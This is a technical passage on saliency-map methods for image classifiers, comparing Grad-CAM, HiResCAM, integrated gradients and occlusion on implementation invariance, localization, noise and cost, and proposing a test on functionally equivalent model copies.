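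Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied the same question by changing the hidden layers. They ran a classifier on an image and on a copy with a visual cue removed, such as the background behind a bird. At a chosen layer, they replaced the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish. If removing the cue from the image lowers the score from 5 to 3, and replacing the activations lowers it to 3.2, the replacement has reproduced 90% of the effect.

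In early layers, the replacement reproduced most of the effect. In deeper layers, the differences between the two runs spread beyond the cue's location, and by the late layers, replacing the activations there no longer undid much of the effect. So a cue can still influence the prediction even when the late-layer activations at its location no longer control that influence. Wang and Lu did not test saliency maps, but their finding matters for Grad-CAM, which normally uses a late layer, because a bright cell's activation may come from a cue elsewhere in the image.

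*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) examines features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that breaks a network's activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. In one image, a feature associated with despair was most active at a patch of empty floor, so a map of the activation would have highlighted the floor. Tracing the activation back to the input showed that a region of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it.

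Vision transformers give a further reason for doubt because they exchange information between all parts of an image. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a bird's attributes from a transformer's features at one part of the bird's body. Features at the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features at the head did, and vice versa.

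Some of this leakage between parts could reflect real correlations, since a bird's wing colour may reveal its species and therefore its head colour. Aniraj and colleagues controlled for this by having the transformer process each part separately, without information from the rest of the bird. This substantially reduced the leakage. The experiment shows what the features contain, but a classifier built on them may not use all of that information.

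### Ways of linking hidden positions to pixels

One remedy is to restrict what the network can use. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a model that first selects a region of the image, then prevents a second network from using anything outside it. Selecting positions in a hidden layer after the network has processed the whole image does not guarantee this restriction, because those positions may already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

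Another option is to train a network to keep its information local. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) does this for classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples and also display enlarged grids. Its training method masks the image according to one of these grids, runs the network again and penalises any change in the grid. Both remedies produce a different network, so they cannot be used to explain one that a user already has.

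*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) traces each hidden position in an existing network back to the pixels that activated it. It works layer by layer, building a pixel map for each position as a weighted sum of the maps for the positions that feed into it. It then combines the maps of the final positions into an explanation of the class score. This explanation needs no enlargement and can follow influence that has moved across the grid.

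### Unused regions and implementation dependence

HiResCAM corrects the averaging error, but its maps still depend on the implementation. Folding a normalisation layer can change them, as an earlier section showed. An edge detector has the opposite problem. It gives the same map for all equivalent networks, but it marks edges in the dead zone as readily as anywhere else.

Enlargement connects the two faults, because it lets a change of implementation move HiResCAM's marks into an unused region. Turning the masked VGG network's last feature maps upside down, and reordering the next layer's weights to match, leaves the class scores the same for every image. The bottom 54 pixel rows still have no effect, but the positions that the network uses are now in the bottom five rows of the grid, over pixel rows 145 to 224. HiResCAM still marks only hidden positions that affect the score, yet the enlarged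 map now covers the 54 unused rows. If the map were equally bright across pixel rows 145 to 224 and dark elsewhere, it would score $\sqrt{54/80}$, or 82 on the scale of the table, instead of 0.

This network is contrived, but it shows that HiResCAM's score of 0 depends on how the grid is arranged as well as on the formula. Draelos and Carin's guarantee covers positions in the hidden layer, and applies to pixels only under an added assumption about how those positions correspond to pixels.

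Tracing the positions back to pixels can remove this assumption. Suppose one divides each activation $A_k(i,j)$ among the pixel values $x_p$ by multiplying each value by the activation's derivative with respect to it. Weighting these shares as HiResCAM does and adding them up gives pixel value $p$

$$\sum_{k,i,j}\frac{\partial h}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\; x_p\,\frac{\partial A_k(i,j)}{\partial x_p} \;=\; x_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p},$$

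by the chain rule. The hidden layer has dropped out, and the result is gradient times input. This map is zero throughout the dead zone and does not change when the feature maps are turned upside down. If one traces the activations back with special rules, as LRP does, the map may still depend on the implementation.

Draelos and Carin prefer to work at a hidden layer because they find pixel-level maps of this kind too noisy to distinguish one class from another.

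## How the two kinds of method compare on ordinarily trained vision models

A mirrored grid of feature maps proves that a Grad-CAM map can depend on the implementation, but nobody has a reason to deploy such a network. Only experiments can show how much this dependence matters in ordinary networks, and what drawbacks come with avoiding it by using an input-based method. Researchers have measured those drawbacks far more thoroughly than the effects of the dependence.

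### Rewriting, retraining and changing the architecture

Researchers compare maps between networks in three ways. They can rewrite one trained network without changing its function, for example by folding a normalisation layer. They can retrain the same architecture from new random weights. Or they can compare different architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer.

Only rewriting a network without changing the function it computes tests implementation invariance. Michiels and colleagues stress that the axiom compares two models "under one shared explanation setup", so the baseline and other settings must stay the same. For Grad-CAM, the setup includes the choice of layer, and a rewritten network may have no matching layer.

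Retraining a network changes the function it computes. Suppose one network recognises churches by their spires, and a retrained copy recognises them by their windows. The two may label every test photograph alike, but covering the spire would affect only the first, so their maps ought to differ. Grad-CAM maps, however, could also differ because the networks implement their functions differently. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between architectures.

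### Photographs that cannot affect the score

Rao, Böhle and Schiele tested attribution methods on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence when shown individually. They then produced an attribution map for one class at a time and measured the share of its positive attribution that fell on that class's photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

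This test has a flaw, because the network receives the whole grid as input. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the fur of one may raise the score for the other breed, and a map that marks both could be correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect its score. Any attribution for that score outside the photograph is then an error, as in the masked VGG network of the previous section, but here the weights come from ordinary training. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to detect methods that mark a class wherever it appears.

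On the disconnected grids, the gradient-based methods were almost perfect because the derivatives with respect to the other photographs are zero. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class because it uses one weight per channel for the whole grid. On the ordinary grids, by contrast, Grad-CAM localized well, while gradient times input and integrated gradients placed positive attribution almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it.

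The scoring rule contributes to this poor result because it counts only positive values. Suppose the right photograph has two neighbouring pixels with attributions of 5 and −3, and another photograph has two with 3 and −3. The net attribution is 2 for the right photograph and 0 for the other, but the right photograph scores only 5/(5 + 3) = 0.625. Averaging each pair before scoring gives 1 and 0, so the right photograph gets a perfect score of 1.

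### How much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. To compare the methods on the same task, Rao and colleagues split each network in two and applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last spatial layer. Integrated gradients and gradient times input localized about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, and Grad-CAM localized poorly at the input and the middle layer. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grids therefore comes from the layer where it is applied rather than from its formula.

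For ResNet-18, the agreement at the last convolutional layer follows from the network's global average pooling, which also makes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree there. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map after one sums the channels and drops negative values. VGG11 has nonlinear layers after its last convolutional layer, so its result is better evidence of how the methods compare.

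An input-based formula is no longer implementation-invariant when applied to a hidden layer. In the earlier folding example, the convolution's outputs were 3, 1, −1 and −3 before folding and 5, 3, 1 and −1 after it. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients at that layer gives 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5 before folding, and 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 after it.

Rao and colleagues also got input-level attributions to localize well by blurring the pixel maps, which lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. On VGG11, with images of 448 by 448 pixels, integrated gradients with a blur 257 pixels wide localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same images more often, with the rank correlation between their localization scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80.

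A blur with fixed settings gives equal results for equal maps, so the blurred map is still implementation invariant. Blurring loses the fine resolution of the pixel map, which Grad-CAM never had, and adds another choice, the width of the blur. It also spreads some attribution across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowered the scores on the disconnected grids.

Blurring helped integrated gradients on ResNet-18 too, but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which VGG11 lacks. When they tested a version of VGG11 with normalisation layers, the benefit for gradient times input disappeared. Folding those layers would not restore it, because gradient times input at the pixels depends only on the function the network computes. Training with normalisation appears to produce functions for which the method works less well.

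### Maps from retrained networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, published in 2023, measured how much maps vary when one trains the same architecture repeatedly. They trained 30 networks from different random weights and computed a map from each for the same image. With $\mu$ for the average map and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation at each pixel, their signal-to-noise ratio is

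$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than what they have in common. These are the averages for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
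| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Grad-CAM at the last layer was the most stable method on every network, and moving it to an earlier layer removed about half or more of its advantage. In separate tests on small networks, wider layers made input gradients more stable, while depth and nonlinear functions made them less stable. Starting ResNet-18 from the same weights each time raised the ratio for the input gradient only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also matters.

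The ratio depends partly on whether the map can have negative values. If the values at a pixel were pure noise around zero, 30 networks would give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. Passing the same normally distributed noise through a ReLU raises the ratio to about 0.68, because there are no longer negative values to cancel the positive ones in the average. Grad-CAM ends in a ReLU, so the ratio of 0.75 for VGG19's intermediate layer is barely above the level for noise, but the last-layer ratios are well above it. A high ratio also doesn't show that a method explains the network, since a method that marked the centre of every image would have an infinite ratio.

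Although Grad-CAM can depend on the implementation, its maps varied the least of the methods compared. So differences in the hidden layers do not dominate its maps when networks share an architecture and training recipe. The experiment cannot show how rewriting a network would affect the maps, because all the networks had the same layers and Woerl and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the same layer in each.

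The meaning of a low ratio depends on what the user wants to learn. Some researchers train a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict a patient's outcome. For them, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks. Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5 but requires training all 30. Someone who audits one deployed network needs that network's map, even if a retrained copy would have relied on other features.

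### Tests with generated patches

Photographs rarely come with a record of what a network used, so Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues generated their own test images in *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022). They started from random noise and optimised a small patch until it raised the score of class A. They then optimised a second patch for class B, requiring that adding or removing it leave the score of class A unchanged. A map for class A should therefore leave the second patch blank.

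They repeated the test on 1,000 images. In a variant with two patches, each affecting its own class, they measured how much the maps for the two classes overlapped. In another, with one patch, they checked whether a method also marked the patch for a class that the patch did not affect. Lower scores are better in all three columns.

| Method | Irrelevant patch | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes |
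|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Input gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Grad-CAM did much better than the gradient methods. But extremal perturbations, an input-based method that searches for the smallest image region that preserves the prediction, did best in the first two columns. The results therefore count against pixel gradients, not against input-based methods in general.

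The condition on the irrelevant patch is also weaker than the dummy axiom, because it restricts the score only when the patch is fully present or fully absent. Let $f = x_1 + x_1x_2(1-x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Adding or removing the second patch never changes the score, so its Shapley value is zero. At (1, 1), however, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is −1, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns the second patch −1/6, because half-fading it would change the score. Both values describe $f$ accurately but would count as errors in this test. Removing patches in the first test also still changed the score by 7% on average, so the irrelevance was only approximate.

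Khakzar and colleagues confirmed that the choice of layer matters. When they moved Grad-CAM++ from the last stage of a ResNet to the stage before it, its score for the irrelevant patch rose from 0.45 to 0.82.

### Where to read a vision transformer

These studies used convolutional networks. Vision transformers now dominate much of computer vision, and they leave the choice of layer more open. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, represents each by a list of numbers called a token, and adds one more token, the class token. In each of 12 blocks, attention lets the tokens exchange information. After the last block, the model computes the class scores from the class token alone.

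Grad-CAM needs a grid, so users arrange the 196 patch tokens in 14 rows of 14 and treat each coordinate of the tokens as a channel. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes this adaptation in a study of breast scans. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six places in each block where a user could read activations. The user can either average the derivatives over the patch tokens or take them from the class token. Together with the raw attention of the class token, which needs no derivatives, these choices give 13 options per block and 156 for the whole model. In the paper's example photograph of a terrier, some maps marked the dog and others looked almost like the reverse.

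Grad-CAM gives a blank map at the output of the last block, the obvious choice of layer. The score doesn't depend on the patch tokens there, so the derivatives with respect to them are zero, and so are the averaged weights. Weights from the class token can produce a visible map, but it shows patch activations that no longer affect the score. Users therefore often read the output of a normalisation step at the start of a block, before attention mixes the tokens. The widely used software library pytorch-grad-cam does the same.

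That location has its own version of the folding problem. The step standardises each token to $\hat{x}$, multiplies it by learned scales, written as a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$, and adds a learned shift $\beta$. The next layer applies weights $W$ and a bias $b$:

$$W(\Gamma\hat{x} + \beta) + b = (W\Gamma)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b).$$

An engineer can therefore merge the scales and the shift into the next layer without changing any output. Grad-CAM's weights compensate for the scales, but the merge subtracts $\sum_k a_k\beta_k$ from the map at every patch. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can then hide some patches or reveal others.

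Most published maps come with too little detail to show which option the researchers used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. For the method, 101 of them cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or related methods for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had made one. The papers came from a few open-access venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

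### A comparison across eight models

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 methods on eight models with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure checks whether the brightest pixel lies within a box around the object. A random pixel does so about 61% of the time, because the objects are large and central. A stricter measure is the share of the whole map that lies within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure. The table shows four of the models. VarGrad, an input-based method, records how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

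| Model | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Integrated gradients, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, while EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less compute and mixes information across the whole image. On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell on the object less often than a random pixel would. The model's last feature maps still form a 7 by 7 grid, but each position responds to the whole image, so its place in the grid is a less reliable guide to where the evidence is in the image.

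Under the stricter measure, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. The older finding that Grad-CAM localizes better therefore holds for only some transformers, and it is partly due to a lenient measure. On Swin-B, however, VarGrad's maps changed drastically after tiny changes to some images.

Rankings of methods carried over only weakly from one model to another, with an average correlation of 0.35. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, a 2026 position paper, takes a similar view in its title. For example, Grad-CAM++ was stable on ResNet-50 but highly unstable on ViT-B/16. Its weights contain a fraction whose denominator is 2 plus the derivative times the sum of the channel's activations. Activations cannot be negative after a ReLU, so the denominator is at least 2 when the derivative is positive. A transformer's activations can be negative,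 so the denominator can be close to zero. With a derivative of 0.5, sums of −3.9 and −4.1 give denominators of 0.05 and −0.05, so a small change in the image can flip the fraction from 20 to −20. Nishankar and colleagues also attribute the instability to near-zero denominators, which they link to attention across the whole image.

Plain Grad-CAM also gave inconsistent results on ViT-B/16. Its average instability was 1.94 with one piece of software and 0.27 with another, although the second figure comes from only 100 images. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to the software and the exact layer. The gap shows how much can depend on details that a phrase like "Grad-CAM on a ViT" leaves out, though it is not a test of implementation invariance.

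None of these localization scores shows which maps describe the models correctly. Nishankar and colleagues tried to measure this by changing groups of pixels and comparing the change in output with the attributions. Every method scored close to zero, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.57). Comparison is also difficult because each architecture may need its own method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) pairs each type of model with a suitable method and also runs RISE on all of them as a common control. RISE does not require choosing a layer, so it can help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the method.

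### Costs and trade-offs

Sending derivatives back through a layer takes roughly as many multiplications as sending activations forward, so a forward and a backward pass can each count as one pass. For one image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, or 2 in total. Grad-CAM at the last layer takes one forward pass and a small part of a backward pass, or little more than 1. Integrated gradients with 50 points takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, or 100. Occlusion with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 positions in each direction, which requires 27 × 27 = 729 forward passes plus one for the original image, or 730.

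Computers can process many of these images at once, so the differences in time are smaller. On Nishankar and colleagues' hardware, 1,000 maps would take about 27 seconds with Grad-CAM, 8 minutes with integrated gradients and 3 hours with occlusion. These times are a rough guide, since they measured a longer time for a single gradient than for SmoothGrad, which averages many gradients.

The table shows these requirements next to the earlier results. The noise row gives the signal-to-noise ratio that Woerl and colleagues reported for ResNet-18 on Imagenette. The class-specificity row gives the scores that Khakzar and colleagues reported for two patches, where lower is better. Neither group tested occlusion.

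| | Grad-CAM, last layer | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | grid of the layer, 7 × 7 for ResNet-50 | every pixel | every pixel | patch size and step |
| Noise | 2.36 | 0.59 | 0.70 | no figure |
| Class specificity | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.34 | no figure |
| Passes per map | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward | 730 forward |
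| Access needed | hidden activations and their derivatives | derivatives at the input | derivatives at the input | outputs only |
| What to report | output, layer and exact point within it, weighting, software | output, scaling of the input | output, scaling of the input, baseline, path, number of points | output, patch size, step, replacement pixels |

Lowering a map's resolution also reduces its noise. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) notes that the layer's grid sets a hard limit on Grad-CAM's resolution. A coarse grid also averages away detail that would vary between networks. Blurring an integrated gradients map has a similar effect, but producing that map takes roughly 100 times as much computation as Grad-CAM.

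### A test on copies of one model

These experiments compare methods on a single network or on networks that compute different functions, so they do not measure how much a map changes when a network's implementation changes but its function stays the same. A direct test would start by making several copies of an ordinary trained classifier.

The tester would fold the normalisation layers in one copy of the model, a kind of replacement that Pahde and colleagues already make before computing explanations. Yvinec and colleagues show that folding changes the function if a nonlinear layer receives the same features as the normalisation layer, so the tester would have to leave those normalisation layers in place.

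Another copy would have rescaled channels. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that works on ResNets and rescales a network's weights to a standard form without changing its function. A third copy would have the image normalisation moved inside the model, which tests the weak point of input-based methods. The last would come from the tool the team uses to export models for deployment. If that tool also rounds the weights to fewer digits, the function changes, and the tester should report that copy separately.

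For a network in which each convolution is followed by normalisation and a ReLU, the formulas predict the following, apart from rounding:

| Copy | Grad-CAM at the convolution's output | Grad-CAM after the ReLU | Score-CAM after the ReLU | Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layers folded | can change | same | same | same |
| Channels rescaled | same | same | can change | same |
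| Image normalisation moved inside | same | same | can change | can change |

Score-CAM can change in the last row because it multiplies the image by a mask, which turns masked pixels mid-grey in one copy and black in the other. The table has no row for the exported copy because the result depends on the export tool. The tester should request "the last convolutional layer" by name, as a typical user would, and also read a point she has matched by hand.

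The report should begin with the largest difference in any class score between the copies, to confirm that they are equivalent. Occlusion maps computed on the same images in the same units are a second check. Sarpong and Commey consider a method strictly implementation invariant if it uses only the model's outputs, as occlusion does. Running the original network twice would show how much variation comes from the hardware.

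To compare the maps themselves, the tester needs a measure that covers every position. In the folding example, the map at the convolution's output changed from 1, 0.33, 0, 0 to 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0. The average difference is about 0.12, but the brightest position is the same, so a test based on the peak would detect no change.

Such numbers can be judged by comparing them with the change caused by retraining the network. If retraining changed the maps by 0.3 on average and folding changed them by 0.02, implementation dependence would be a minor concern for that classifier. If folding changed them by 0.2 instead, a routine deployment step would alter the explanation two thirds as much as training a new network.
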